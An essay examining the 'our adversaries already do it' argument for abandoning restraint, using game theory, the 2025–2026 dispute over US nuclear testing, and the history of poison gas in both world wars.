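# "Our adversaries already do it": how the argument has shaped decisions on restraint, from poison gas to AI

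## The argument and how to test it

The reciprocity argument is the claim that a government or company may, or must, do something because its adversaries already do it or soon will. Officials have used it to defend poison gas, secret operations abroad, the hacking of foreign computer systems and military uses of AI. AI companies use a version of it to explain why they cannot slow down alone. The argument's strength depends on facts about the adversary, which are often secret, and on a guess about what the adversary would do if its rival held back.

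Nuclear testing is a recent example. On 30 October 2025 President Donald Trump wrote on Truth Social that because of "other countries' testing programs" he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing American nuclear weapons "on an equal basis". The United States had last exploded one in September 1992 and had observed a moratorium since. Its laboratories maintain the stockpile without nuclear explosions, partly through "subcritical" experiments, which stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. According to an analysis from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, no American official has claimed a technical need to resume testing. The case for resuming rests entirely on equality and reciprocity, so it is an unusually pure example of the argument that adversaries already do it.

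### The parts of the argument

Three premises lead to the conclusion:

1. They do it (a fact).
2. They will go on doing it whatever we do (a prediction).
3. If they do it and we abstain, we end up worse off than if we both did it (a judgement of cost).
4. So we should do it.

Even the first premise can be hard to settle. For years the State Department has reported that some Russian activities break the "zero-yield" standard, under which any self-sustaining chain reaction counts as a test. Schneider (2025), in *President Trump Is Correct About Adversary Nuclear Testing*, defends Trump's claim with a 2019 statement by the head of the Pentagon's intelligence agency, who said that Russia was "probably" not keeping to that standard. More recently, Thomas DiNanno (2026), the American under secretary of state for arms control, alleged in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States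 Delegation* that China had set off a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 and had tried to hide such tests from seismometers. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) firmly denied this. The CTBTO (2026), which runs the worldwide network of test monitors, confirmed two very small seismic events that day, twelve seconds apart, but could not determine their cause because the network can identify explosions only from about 500 tonnes of TNT upwards. Washington may hold other evidence, but on the public record the claim about China is neither proven nor disproven.

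"It" can also refer to tests of very different sizes. The small Russian tests that Washington alleges might have yields of up to perhaps two kilograms of TNT. A second American official put the 2020 explosion at ten tons, or more if China had muffled it. Testing "on an equal basis" could therefore mean tests of either size, though one is about 5,000 times larger than the other, and evidence for the smaller tests does not support the larger ones.

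The second premise, the prediction, is weaker for large tests than for small ones. In 2023 Moscow withdrew its ratification of the treaty banning nuclear tests but, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026), said that it would not resume testing unless the United States did so first. After Trump's post, PBS reported, the Kremlin warned that it would respond in kind. This is conditional restraint, which means holding back only as long as the rival does. If the Russian statements are honest, an American explosion would lead to Russian explosions that would otherwise not happen, and the prediction is wrong. Tiny covert tests fit the prediction better, because if they took place at all, it was while the United States was abstaining.

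A Chinese test may well leave the United States worse off than if nobody had tested. But the premise about cost holds only if American tests would repair that damage, and the evidence that they would is thin. The Hoover analysis cites a 2012 report by the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, which found that very small tests could help Russia somewhat to maintain its arsenal but would be of limited value to the United States, which has better tools. The United States has also carried out 1,030 nuclear tests, compared with 715 for Russia and 45 for China, and a general return to testing would erode that lead.

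The step from the premises to the conclusion also needs checking, because "may" and "must" are different claims. "On an equal basis" sounds like the weaker one, that the rival's breach releases us from our own promise. That release doesn't by itself give us a reason to act. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association rejects the conclusion even if the accusations are true. *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Kimball, 2026) argues that American nuclear explosions of any size would set off testing worldwide and improve the arsenals of America's adversaries. Despite the title, this is mostly an objection to the argument's prediction and its estimate of harm.

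A related argument is "if we do not do it, someone else will". An arms exporter may say that abstaining makes no difference because a competitor would fill the order anyway. This argument does not depend on there being an adversary. Someone who makes the reciprocity argument, by contrast, believes that abstaining makes a large difference to the side that abstains. Evidence that few others could supply the weapon, or that they would supply it later or in smaller numbers, would answer the exporter but not a government whose enemy already has it.

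People also draw conclusions of very different strength from the same fact. Proof that an enemy owns a weapon, for example, is a fair argument for owning one too but a poor argument for using it first. Retaliation in kind, which means answering a weapon or practice with the same one, presupposes that the rival has actually used it. A deterrent stockpile presupposes only that the rival could use the weapon and would hesitate if it expected the same in return. A government can hold such a stockpile under a promise of no first use, meaning that it will use the weapon only after the other side has. Using the weapon first is much harder to justify, because the rival has not yet used it and the case depends entirely on the prediction that it will.

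### Two games

Whether restraint makes sense also depends on what each side wants most. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, offers two simple models. In both, two sides choose at the same time whether to hold back or act. Four letters stand for what the possible outcomes are worth to us, and the numbers are illustrative.

| We | The rival | Worth to us | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |
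|---|---|---|---|---|
| hold back | holds back | R | 4 | 3 |
| act | holds back | T | 3 | 4 |
| act | acts | P | 2 | 2 |
| hold back | acts | S | 1 | 1 |

The assurance game is also called the stag hunt, after a story in Rousseau. Hunters who work together catch a stag, but if one of them leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. They all prefer stag, but they may all end up chasing rabbits, because a hunter who doubts the others will stay does better to leave first. The political scientist Robert Jervis applied the game to relations between states in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978).

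How much doubt is too much? Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. Restraint then brings us pR + (1 − p)S on average, and acting brings pT + (1 − p)P. Restraint is the better choice when

p > (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

With the numbers in the table, the threshold is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5, so restraint is the better choice if the rival is more likely than not to hold back. If being the only side to hold back would be a disaster, so that S is −2 instead of 1, the threshold rises to 4/(1 + 4), or 0.8. A 60 per cent chance that the rival will hold back is enough to justify restraint in the first case but not in the second, even though the rival is equally trustworthy in both.

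Jervis thought this fear of being exploited drives conflict between states more than anything else. A state that can survive being cheated has time to wait and see what the other does. One of his examples is the American dispute over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, where the argument took its "they soon will" form. Opponents thought the United States was secure enough to survive a Soviet lead. Advocates replied that if the Soviet Union got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". The two sides could have agreed on every fact about the Soviet programme and still disagreed, because they assigned different values to S.

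In the prisoner's dilemma T is higher than R, so each side would most like to act while the other holds back. Acting is better whatever the rival does (4 against 3 if it holds back, 2 against 1 if it does not), so both act and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. In a single round, a government would act even if it trusted its rivals to hold back, so the claim that they "already do it" does not affect its decision. The claim does make a difference in the assurance game, and in a prisoner's dilemma that the two sides play repeatedly.

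Sometimes leaving out one outcome settles the matter before anyone assigns numbers. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum by W. G. Nicholson about a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Nicholson considered what would happen if Britain alone built a line, if Russia alone did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. He left out R, the outcome if neither built. By his own account, two railways would cancel each other out at considerable expense, so both governments would have been better off if neither had built than if both had.

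### The security dilemma

Both games treat the rival's wishes as fixed, but in practice its plans are partly a response to ours. Jervis calls this problem the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open. The same navy could raid any coast and cut off any colony, and Germans knew that Britain could threaten their trade and colonies in a quarrel. When Germany built its own fleet, the British thought it could only be meant for use against them, a view Jervis calls half correct.

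Two governments in this position can both make the reciprocity argument and tell the truth about each other's weapons. Their predictions may still both be false, since each is arming at least partly because the other is.

Officials who overlook this tend to treat a rival's reaction as proof of bad intentions. In 1949 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told the Senate that the NATO treaty was aimed solely at armed aggression, and that any nation that felt threatened by it should remember the biblical line about the guilty who flee when nobody pursues them. By that reasoning, any Soviet objection would be an admission of guilt. The opposite mistake can be worse. Jervis argues that British leaders in the 1930s believed Hitler had limited grievances and that fair treatment would satisfy him, partly because of their beliefs about what had caused the previous war. The security dilemma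 therefore doesn't always answer the reciprocity argument, because some rivals do continue whatever anyone else does, and it is hard to recognise them in time.

### Repeated rounds and detection lag

States and companies usually deal with each other more than once, and this changes the prisoner's dilemma. If neither side knows when the game will end, a side that cheats for a gain today may lose all the benefits of later cooperation. The political scientist Robert Axelrod (2000) calls this the "shadow of the future".

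How long the shadow has to be depends on how quickly cheating comes to light. Let d be the weight that a side gives to the next round compared with the present one, so that a patient government has a d close to 1. Let k be the detection lag, the time between a violation and its discovery by the other side, measured in rounds. Suppose that once the other side discovers a violation it stops holding back for good. A cheat then collects T for k rounds and P in every round after that, where an honest player would have collected R throughout. Adding up the two streams shows that cheating brings no gain as long as

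d^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With T = 4, R = 3 and P = 2, the right-hand side is 0.5. If discovery takes one round, d must be at least 0.5, and if it takes three, d must be at least about 0.79, the cube root of 0.5. For a government with a d of 0.6, keeping the agreement is worth 7.5 in total, while cheating is worth 7.0 if discovery takes one round and about 8.9 if it takes three. The same government, with the same preferences, would therefore keep the agreement if discovery took one round but break it if discovery took three.

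Checking matters because a cheat who is discovered late gains for longer and is punished later. The honest side gets S in every round until it finds out, so a government that expects to find out late has a reason to break the agreement first. Jervis concedes that even perfect inspection cannot guarantee a rival's future intentions, but it can relieve immediate worries and give warning, which is often enough to make cooperation possible now. He adds that two sides can get a similar benefit by splitting one large bargain into many small ones, so that neither loses much if the other cheats at any single step.

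The calculation describes verified mutual restraint, in which both sides agree to hold back and each can check the other's compliance. Under unilateral restraint, one side holds back without any promise that its rival will do the same, and a rival that acts faces no such penalty. DiNanno used the term more loosely when he announced "the end of U.S. unilateral restraint" in February 2026, the day after New START expired. That treaty limited both Russian and American long-range nuclear forces and provided for inspections. He had a point about China, which had accepted no limits, but American restraint was unilateral only towards China. He also had a point about promises without checks. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced deep cuts in short-range nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev promised to reciprocate. By DiNanno's account, the United States carried out its cuts, while Russia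 went on to modernise and expand its short-range nuclear forces.

Discovery alone does not deter cheating. DiNanno quoted the strategist Fred Iklé, who wrote in 1961 that what counts is the political and military consequences after a violation is discovered. In the formula, a violation that the other side discovers but ignores benefits the cheat as much as one that is never discovered.

If the United States is right that China tested a nuclear device in June 2020, more than five and a half years passed before the public accusation. China allegedly hid the test by "decoupling", setting off the device in a large underground chamber so that less of the shock reached the surrounding rock. In September 2026 the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons detonated conventional explosives in a Nevada tunnel to learn how to recognise such muffled blasts (NNSA 2026). This experiment is also a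 response to the alleged Chinese test, and it could shorten the delay in detection without breaking the testing moratorium.

Tit-for-tat is milder than a permanent breakdown after one violation. Each side holds back in the first round, then does whatever the other did in the previous one. The rule won both computer tournaments Axelrod ran around 1980, and it resembles what governments often mean by reciprocity. But it is vulnerable to mistakes. If both sides follow it and one mistakes an innocent act for a violation, that side retaliates, the other responds in kind, and they keep taking turns retaliating until another mistake breaks the pattern. With the numbers in the table, each side then averages 2.5 a round instead of 3, and a second mistake can leave both acting in every round.

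Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared three remedies. A generous player lets some apparent violations pass. A contrite player accepts punishment for its own mistakes without hitting back. A third strategy, Pavlov, changes its move whenever the last round went badly, instead of reciprocating. In another tournament with random errors, generous strategies did well and plain tit-for-tat did rather poorly. Generosity is a disadvantage against a rival that really is cheating, so the quality of the evidence matters a great deal. Two faint tremors in western China are the sort of signal a strict reciprocator could misread.

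### Four questions for every case

One test of the argument is whether its factual claim was true. What officials knew when they decided should be judged separately from what came out later, because they may have been honestly mistaken or have guessed correctly without good evidence. The rival must also have been doing the same thing, on roughly the same scale.

Asking whether the rival responded to what we did tests the prediction. This is the hardest of the four questions to answer from history, because a rival that stopped after we did may have had its own reasons, and one that carried on may never have believed we had stopped.

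Any loss from holding back should be measured against a world in which both sides acted, including whatever the rival would have done in reply. In the case of nuclear testing, the people best placed to identify such a loss have not identified one. According to Kimball, both NNSA and the military command in charge of American nuclear forces have reaffirmed that there is no technical or military basis for new explosions.

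One test of the argument is whether compliance could be verified, because if it could, a state had more options than matching its rival or abstaining alone. Nuclear testing is a mixed case. The test ban treaty provides for inspections that could settle a dispute like the one over June 2020, but only once it enters into force, which still requires nine ratifications, according to the CTBTO. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the NNSA, suggested that the United States, Russia and China might observe one another's subcritical experiments with radiation detectors. American and Chinese officials have since discussed visits to each other's nuclear laboratories, an idea China raised first, according to a CNN report relayed in CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026). Kimball cites an internal NNSA plan from February 2026 that still envisages carrying out Trump's testing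 order before the end of 2028.

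## Poison gas in the First World War

The main powers that went to war in 1914 had already promised one another not to use gas shells. In the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, from the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, they agreed not to use projectiles "the sole object of which" was to spread "asphyxiating or deleterious gases". Britain joined only in August 1907, according to the UK Treaty Series (1907). The promise applied only to wars between countries that had made it, and it lapsed once a country that had not made it joined either side.

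According to Schmidt (2017), in *Preparing for Poison Warfare*, the Hague ban on gas projectiles did not cover irritants such as tear gas, gas delivered by other means, or shells that scattered metal fragments as well as gas. A separate Hague convention prohibited "poison or poisoned arms". The legal historian Miloš Vec's survey of how lawyers read that rule before 1915, in *One Hundred Years of Chemical Warfare* (Friedrich, Hoffmann et al., 2017), shows that they mostly had poisoned wells and food in mind and that hardly anyone discussed gas.

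The United States did not join the Declaration. Its naval delegate, Captain Alfred Thayer Mahan, argued that a future weapon might prove decisive without causing superfluous suffering, according to The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament. Frederick Holls, another member of the delegation, records in *The Peace Conference at The Hague* (1900) that Mahan's army colleague, Captain William Crozier, also did not think limits on military inventions helped the cause of peace. Mahan wanted to keep an option open. He was not making the reciprocity argument, since no rival had gas shells yet. His refusal also had a legal effect he may not have intended. On a strict reading, the Declaration stopped binding anyone in the war once the United States entered it in April 1917.

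### The German decision

By the autumn of 1914 the armies in France and Belgium had dug in, and neither side could break through. The German chief of staff, Erich von Falkenhayn, set up a committee to look for chemicals that might help. In October the Germans fired shells containing a sneezing powder at the British, who suffered no noticeable harm. In January 1915 they fired about 18,000 tear-gas shells at the Russians near Bolimów, in Poland, but the liquid hardly evaporated in the cold. Falkenhayn then asked for something lethal. The chemist Fritz Haber proposed chlorine, which is heavier than air and sinks into trenches.

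Haber preferred to fire the chlorine in shells but, according to Friedrich and colleagues, settled for releasing it from cylinders because the army needed to save ammunition. Schmidt thinks the cylinders also had a legal purpose, since the Declaration mentioned only projectiles. No document records the precise motive, but if shells were short anyway, someone may have noticed the legal advantage only later.

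German troops buried 5,730 cylinders along about six kilometres of front near Ypres, in Belgium. They called off seven attempts because of the wind. On the afternoon of 22 April 1915 they released 150 tons of chlorine, and thousands of French and Algerian soldiers fled. The Germans took about 1,800 prisoners and more than 50 guns but had no reserves ready to advance further. Falkenhayn had not provided them because he doubted the gas would work and saw the attack mainly as cover for moving troops to the east. Allied propaganda put the dead at 5,000. A common later estimate is about 1,000 dead and 5,000 injured, and some historians think even that is too high.

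Some German officers expected others to copy Germany's use of gas. Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria worried that the Allies would retaliate in kind and that the prevailing westerly wind would favour them. Two days after the attack, another officer, Rudolph Binding, wrote in his diary that the world would "rage about it first and then imitate us".

### "The French did it first"

German officials defended the attack partly by pointing to French gas, and there was some truth in this. French soldiers had fired rifle grenades filled with tear gas since August 1914, two months before the first German irritant shells, although Thomas Faith's encyclopedia article *Gas warfare* (1914-1918-online) calls the grenades extremely ineffective. A French note of February 1915 gave instructions for using "suffocating" grenades and cartridges. Olivier Lepick, who wrote the chapter on France in Friedrich and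 colleagues, accepts that these munitions existed and that France had used chemical agents in battle before Ypres, but describes the agents as non-lethal.

Haber disagreed about the last point. In the 1920s he called ethyl bromoacetate, the filling of the French grenades, highly toxic, and another chapter in the same book describes it as lethal. The substance is poisonous, but the grenades never produced enough of it in the air to do much harm. A few ineffective grenades are hardly comparable to 150 tons of chlorine, and Germany had already answered them with irritant shells of its own.

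The claim that the Allies would soon have used lethal gas is harder to dismiss. Lepick says both France and Britain were planning possible chemical operations by April 1915, and Faith mentions British research on sulphur dioxide as well as tear gas. But France had bought all its liquid chlorine from Germany before the war and would need months to build its own factories. The Germans knew this. They had reason to think the Allies were interested in gas, but not that a French attack on the scale of Ypres was close.

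After the war, a committee of the German parliament concluded that France had broken the agreement first and that Germany had merely taken a countermeasure. According to Vec, modern historians reject this and hold that the Germans wanted to use gas for reasons of their own. Vec also points out that a reprisal is an otherwise illegal act excused by an earlier wrong, so anyone who calls Ypres a reprisal admits that it broke the law.

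That is hard to reconcile with the other German defence, that the attack was legal because cylinders are not projectiles. The British prime minister, Herbert Asquith, partly accepted this legal defence. On 26 April he told King George V that the German method was "not perhaps an infraction of the literal terms" of the agreement. His government took a firmer line in public. On 18 May a minister, Harold Tennant, replied to a question in Parliament that "obviously the diffusion of the gases was the object of the prohibition", whatever the means (Hansard, the official record of debates, 1915). Tennant's reading is the more natural one, but under it Britain also broke the agreement when it used gas four months later.

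### From Ypres to Loos

On 23 April Sir John French, who commanded the British army in France, asked London for gas of "the most effective kind". The war minister, Lord Kitchener, answered that gas was against the rules of war and that he must consult the government "before we fall to the level of the degraded Germans". The cabinet discussed it at several meetings, and in May the Archbishop of Canterbury and the Bishop of London urged the government not to use gas. None of this changed the outcome. Kitchener had already told one of the chemists he sent to investigate to "do his damnedest" so that Britain could soon retaliate.

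France decided in less than 48 hours and, according to Lepick, without any real political debate. Its government reasoned that the German attack had released it from its promise, which is the "may" form of the argument. In a press statement of 2 June, it then used the "must" form, saying that no government could leave such attacks unanswered without endangering its own troops.

Gas masks helped the troops more than retaliating with gas did, and sooner. Chlorine is fairly easy to filter, and by mid-May the French army had distributed more than 500,000 simple masks. Britain issued 2.5 million impregnated hoods in June. The chance of another surprise like Ypres was therefore shrinking well before any Allied army could release gas.

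The argument for using gas began as a reply to a German crime, but by the summer British generals also hoped to win a breakthrough with it. Sir Douglas Haig had doubts about the attack planned at Loos, in northern France. After seeing a successful gas trial in August, he wrote that "decisive results were to be expected" with gas and that the army should not attack without it.

At Loos on 25 September 1915, British specialists set out to release 150 tons of chlorine from 5,500 cylinders, almost exactly the quantities the Germans had used. The air was nearly still. The gas helped two divisions advance on the right of the front, but elsewhere it hung around the British trenches. In the first three days it caused 2,639 British casualties, seven of them fatal. Britain suffered about 59,000 casualties in the whole battle and achieved no breakthrough. Schmidt adds that Britain used a new mortar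 at Loos whose sole purpose was to fire chemical projectiles, and that this made it the first country to break the literal terms of the Hague agreement. That is true only if French tear-gas grenades do not count, and lawyers disagreed about whether they did.

### Matching gas for gas

Germany was the first to use each of the war's three main gases, starting with chlorine. Chlorine and phosgene both damage the lungs, but soldiers needed better masks to protect them from phosgene. Mustard gas burns and blisters the skin through clothing, so a mask could usually save a soldier's life but could not prevent burns that left him unable to fight.

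| Gas | First German use | First Allied use | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | April 1915 | Britain, September 1915 | 5 months |
| | | France, February 1916 | 10 months |
| Phosgene | December 1915 | France, February 1916 | 2 months |
| | | Britain, by summer 1916 | about 6 months |
| Mustard gas | July 1917 | France, spring or summer 1918 | 8 to 12 months |
| | | Britain, September 1918 | 14 months |

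The Allies introduced some gas weapons before Germany did. The French were the first to put phosgene in artillery shells, in February 1916, and Germany replied that spring with shells containing a related gas. Later in 1916 the British introduced the Livens projector, a cheap buried tube that fired a large canister of gas. Thousands of projectors fired together could cover a target with gas before the men there got their masks on.

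These delays came from building factories, which took months, and hardly at all from detecting the gas. Allied experts identified chlorine within a day or so and mustard gas within four days. The formula for repeated games in the previous section used the time until discovery, on the assumption that punishment follows at once. In a war like this one, the time until the rival can retaliate matters more, and a government that expects its enemy to need ten months is strongly tempted to go first.

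### Casualties

In 1937 Augustin Prentiss, an American officer, gave the highest common estimate, about 1.3 million injured and 90,000 dead. Jones, in *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War*, gives a total of about half a million victims. Faith's table has a similar total, 496,000 killed and wounded, but covers only the four countries with reliable data: 186,000 for Britain, 130,000 for France, 107,000 for Germany and 73,000 for the United States. The missing armies probably explain much of the gap, especially Russia's, whose losses historians still dispute. Even the better national figures are uncertain, partly because doctors suspected some men of faking their symptoms.

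Gas injured far more people than it killed. Between July 1917 and November 1918, British medical stations near the front admitted 160,970 gas casualties, of whom 1,859 died, just over one per cent. Mustard gas caused 77 per cent of these casualties. On Prentiss's figures, gas caused about one per cent of the war's ten million or more military deaths.

### Escalation and its results

The Allies predicted that Germany would keep using gas whatever they did. This prediction was tested fairly well, because for a time the Allies could not retaliate with gas. Germany attacked with gas again on 24 April and four times in May, all before Britain had released any. The Russians needed more than a year to respond with gas, and German troops launched at least ten cloud attacks against them over eighteen months. The test was imperfect because the Allies were unable to retaliate rather than choosing not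 to, and a German general who expected them to retaliate eventually had good reason to use gas while they could not. Still, nothing suggests that Germany would have stopped if the Allies had promised not to use gas.

The corresponding German prediction, that France would have escalated anyway, is much weaker. France had experimented with gas, but it decided to build a lethal arsenal in response to the attack at Ypres, within two days of it.

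Allied retaliation did not stop Germany from escalating its use of gas. Germany released phosgene less than three months after the British gas attack at Loos, and introduced mustard gas in 1917, when both sides had large gas forces. By the end of the war, about half of the shells Germany fired contained chemicals, compared with about 35 per cent for France and 25 per cent for Britain. Fear of retaliation may have deterred some attacks without leaving a record, but it did not prevent the major escalations.

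Whether retaliating with gas helped the Allies win is more disputed. Major-General Charles Foulkes, who ran the British gas forces, said that gas wore down German morale in 1918 and contributed to the Allied victory. He relied heavily on prisoners' testimony, much of which later historians have discounted. The official British historian, J. E. Edmonds, concluded in 1947 that gas "made war uncomfortable, to no purpose". That is probably too harsh, because British gas forced German soldiers to fight for hours in masks and killed the horses that brought up their ammunition, and British troops felt at a disadvantage while only the Germans had mustard gas. An army that abstained would have suffered these effects without inflicting them. The Allies could therefore reasonably argue that holding back would put them at a disadvantage, but they had a poor case that retaliation would be decisive.

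Rupprecht was right that the wind would favor Germany's enemies. The British launched about 150 gas-cloud attacks and the Germans about 50. Haber himself thought that gas could shorten the war only if Germany won before its enemies caught up. According to Friedrich and colleagues, he opposed using mustard gas in 1917 unless victory was possible within a year. The army used it anyway, and French mustard gas arrived at about the time he had feared.

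In February 1918 the International Committee of the Red Cross asked all sides to give up gas and proposed a treaty. Compliance would have been easy to check, because victims notice a gas attack at once. The Allies replied that their own use was a reprisal. Germany still had a lead in mustard gas and the Allies were working to close it, so neither side probably saw much to gain from stopping then. The fighting ended nine months later without an agreement, and governments did not return to a general ban on using gas until the Geneva Protocol of 1925.

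## Why gas was held back in the Second World War

The Geneva Protocol began as an American proposal to stop the export of poison gas. Theodore Burton, the American delegate to a League of Nations conference on the arms trade, introduced the proposal in May 1925. Countries without a large chemical industry objected that the producers would keep their own gas while everyone else could no longer buy any. Some delegates also worried about the Soviet Union, which had stayed away and might accept no limits. According to Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, the conference's lawyers could not agree that international law already prohibited gas in war. The delegates dropped the export ban and wrote a separate agreement, barely a page long, against using gas. At Poland's suggestion, they also included "bacteriological methods of warfare".

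The parties agreed "to be bound as between themselves", which in Zanders's reading made the Protocol a contract. It protected only countries that had joined, and if one of them broke it, the victim could reply with gas. When they ratified, France, the Soviet Union and Britain declared that the Protocol would no longer bind them if an enemy, or an enemy's ally, failed to respect it, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use in War of Asphyxiating, Poisonous...* These reservations turned the Protocol into a promise between its parties not to use gas first. Countries could still develop, make and store it. The Protocol had no provisions for verification, and NTI, an American organisation that works on weapons of mass destruction, classes it as a rule of warfare rather than an arms control agreement.

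The United States signed the Geneva Protocol but did not ratify it for fifty years. In 1922 the Senate had approved a similar ban by 72 votes to none, in a treaty that never took effect because France objected to its rules on submarines. The Protocol reached the Senate floor only in December 1926, and its opponents had used the delay to lobby against it. The army's Chemical Warfare Service was fighting for its existence. The American Chemical Society, whose members included hundreds of the Service's wartime chemists, told senators that "any effective weapon available will be used". This extended the reciprocity argument's prediction to every rival and every weapon.

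According to the encyclopedia article *Geneva Protocol on Chemical Warfare*, supporters of stockpiling also argued that possessing gas was the best deterrent. They may have been right, but the Protocol did not forbid stockpiles. A more relevant worry was that Congress would not pay for a weapon the country had promised not to use first.

Senator David Reed wanted gas for a different use, fighting "the next savage race" (quoted in Price and Tannenwald, *Norms and Deterrence*, 1996). He thought it kinder to blind such people for an hour than to riddle them with shrapnel. Such an enemy would have had no gas, so Reed's case did not depend on what adversaries did. The Protocol's supporters could not find a two-thirds majority, and the Senate did not vote on the treaty until 1974.

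### Ethiopia and China

Italy joined the Protocol in 1928. Ethiopia joined on 7 October 1935, four days after Italian troops invaded it. On 27 October Benito Mussolini authorised one of his commanders to use gas as a last resort, and from December Italian aircraft dropped bombs filled with mustard gas and later sprayed it as a liquid. The Ethiopians had almost no masks, many fought barefoot, and they had no gas to retaliate with.

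Italy defended itself by accusing Ethiopia of other crimes, including the use of expanding bullets and the killing of a captured pilot, and called its own use of gas a lawful reprisal. But the pilot died in late December, two months after Mussolini's order. Italian officials could not say that Ethiopia already used gas, so they argued that it did not deserve protection. They called it "not worthy of the rank of a civilized nation", in a passage that Price and Tannenwald quote. The League had imposed economic sanctions over the invasion, but it left out oil, and it lifted the sanctions in July 1936 after Italy had won.

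Japan signed the Protocol but did not ratify it until 1970. Its army in China started with tear gas and vomiting agents, then moved on to mustard gas and lewisite, which both blister the skin. Chinese troops had few masks and could not retaliate on any significant scale. In June 1942 President Franklin Roosevelt warned that the United States would retaliate "in kind and in full measure" if Japan kept using gas, but it did not do so when Japan continued.

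The British had little doubt by then that the reports from China were true. The army preferred to ignore them, because a British response might have led Japan to use gas against India, which was poorly protected. By 1944 India was no longer at risk, but the chiefs of staff still refused to accept the evidence. According to a post on the academic blog Duck of Minerva (2013), governments after 1918 generally avoided using gas against each other but "more quietly tolerated" its use outside the industrialised world. Ethiopia and China had no choice but to hold back, and their restraint did not protect them.

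### Promises and accidents in Europe

Britain and Germany promised each other in September 1939 to observe the Protocol, but neither relied on the other's promise. Britain had already handed out tens of millions of gas masks, and in June 1940, when a German invasion seemed close, the head of the British army, Sir John Dill, proposed using mustard gas against the landing beaches. Britain would then have broken its promise by using gas first. One of Dill's generals protested that some people would wonder whether it mattered which side won. Winston Churchill, the prime minister, wanted the gas ready anyway. The Germans never landed, so nobody knows whether he would have used it.

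In 1942 Stalin feared a German gas attack, and Churchill publicly promised that Britain would respond to one by using gas against Germany. The promise alarmed his chiefs of staff because they could not check a Soviet claim that the Germans had used gas, and a mistaken report from the eastern front could have started a gas war that reached British cities.

On 8 June 1943, Roosevelt said that the United States would not use gas weapons "unless they are first used by our enemies", in which case it would retaliate as fully as it could. This was the promise that the Senate had declined to make by treaty, with the same condition that Britain and France had attached to theirs.

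Several incidents could have ended this restraint. Polish soldiers defending a bridge at Jasło in September 1939 used mustard gas and killed some of the attacking Germans. The German command assumed, correctly, that the Polish high command had not ordered it. In the summer of 1941 the German command received five reports of Soviet gas attacks. Twelve German soldiers had mustard burns, but the command concluded that at most one gas bomb had fallen and took no further action. At Anzio, in Italy, a German shell hit an Allied depot and released a cloud of gas that drifted towards the German lines. The Allied commander sent word that it was an accident, and the German commander believed him.

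The worst accident happened in the Italian port of Bari on 2 December 1943. German bombers hit the *John Harvey*, an American ship with a secret cargo of 2,000 mustard-gas bombs, which the Allies had brought to Italy in case they needed to retaliate. Mustard mixed with the oil in the harbour, where sailors were swimming, and fumes drifted over the town. The doctors did not know at first what they were treating. More than 600 servicemen and sailors had mustard injuries, and over 80 of them died. Nobody counted the civilian victims properly, but by one estimate the bombs and gas together killed about 1,000. The Allies censored the news, and when it began to get out they prepared a statement admitting the accident and repeating that they would not use gas first.

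Plain tit-for-tat would have been dangerous in these cases because most signs of gas use were ambiguous and some came from real gas. Both sides behaved more like the generous strategies in the computer tournaments described earlier, which let some apparent violations pass. They could do so safely because the violations were small and neither side was looking for a reason to start gas warfare.

### Churchill's request and Germany's nerve agents

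German flying bombs began to hit London in June 1944. On 6 July Churchill asked his military staff for "a cold-blooded calculation" of whether using gas would benefit Britain. He would use gas only if it was a matter of life or death for Britain or would shorten the war by a year. He dismissed morality as a matter of fashion, since in the previous war everybody had used gas and thought the bombing of open cities forbidden, and now the reverse was true. He believed that only fear of retaliation had kept Germany from using gas.

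The military planners answered at the end of July that using gas would not be worthwhile. They thought it might help if the armies in France or Italy got stuck. Otherwise, German retaliation would slow an Allied advance that was going reasonably well, and it would expose London to gas attacks. The air staff trusted high explosives and incendiaries and did not want their bombers to carry gas instead. The chiefs of staff also thought the German government could control a frightened population more easily than the British government could. Churchill was not convinced, but he gave way, complaining that he could not fight "the parsons and the warriors at the same time".

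The planners did not know how bad German retaliation might have been. In late 1936 Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at the German company IG Farben, discovered tabun, the first nerve agent, while looking for insecticides. Nerve agents disable an enzyme that the body needs to switch off signals from nerves to muscles, and a small dose can kill within minutes if it is inhaled or absorbed through the skin. Sarin, an even more poisonous agent, followed in 1938. A factory in Silesia made about 12,000 tons of tabun from 1942. The Allies had nothing comparable and learned what tabun was only when they captured German shells in April 1945.

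Hitler did not know that Germany was ahead in nerve agents. In May 1943 he asked Otto Ambros, a director of IG Farben, what chemical weapons the Allies had. Ambros said after the war that he had told Hitler the Allies could make far more mustard gas than Germany and probably knew about nerve agents too, because the chemistry had been in scientific journals for decades. He gave this account while facing trial, so it may be self-serving. If it is accurate, the false belief that the Allies had nerve agents made Germany less likely to use them, since Hitler would have expected the Allies to retaliate in kind.

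### Proposals to use gas against Japan

American officers first pressed for gas in the Pacific after the costly landing on Tarawa in November 1943. Japanese troops fought from caves and tunnels, where a gas heavier than air would have been very effective. On 29 May 1945, during the battle for Okinawa, the army's chief of staff, General George Marshall, suggested to the secretary of war a limited use of gas, perhaps mustard gas, to sicken the defenders. He thought it no less humane than flamethrowers. In June the Chemical Warfare Service completed a much larger plan for gas attacks on Japanese cities, which it estimated might kill five million people. Japan surrendered in August before any president had to decide whether to use gas.

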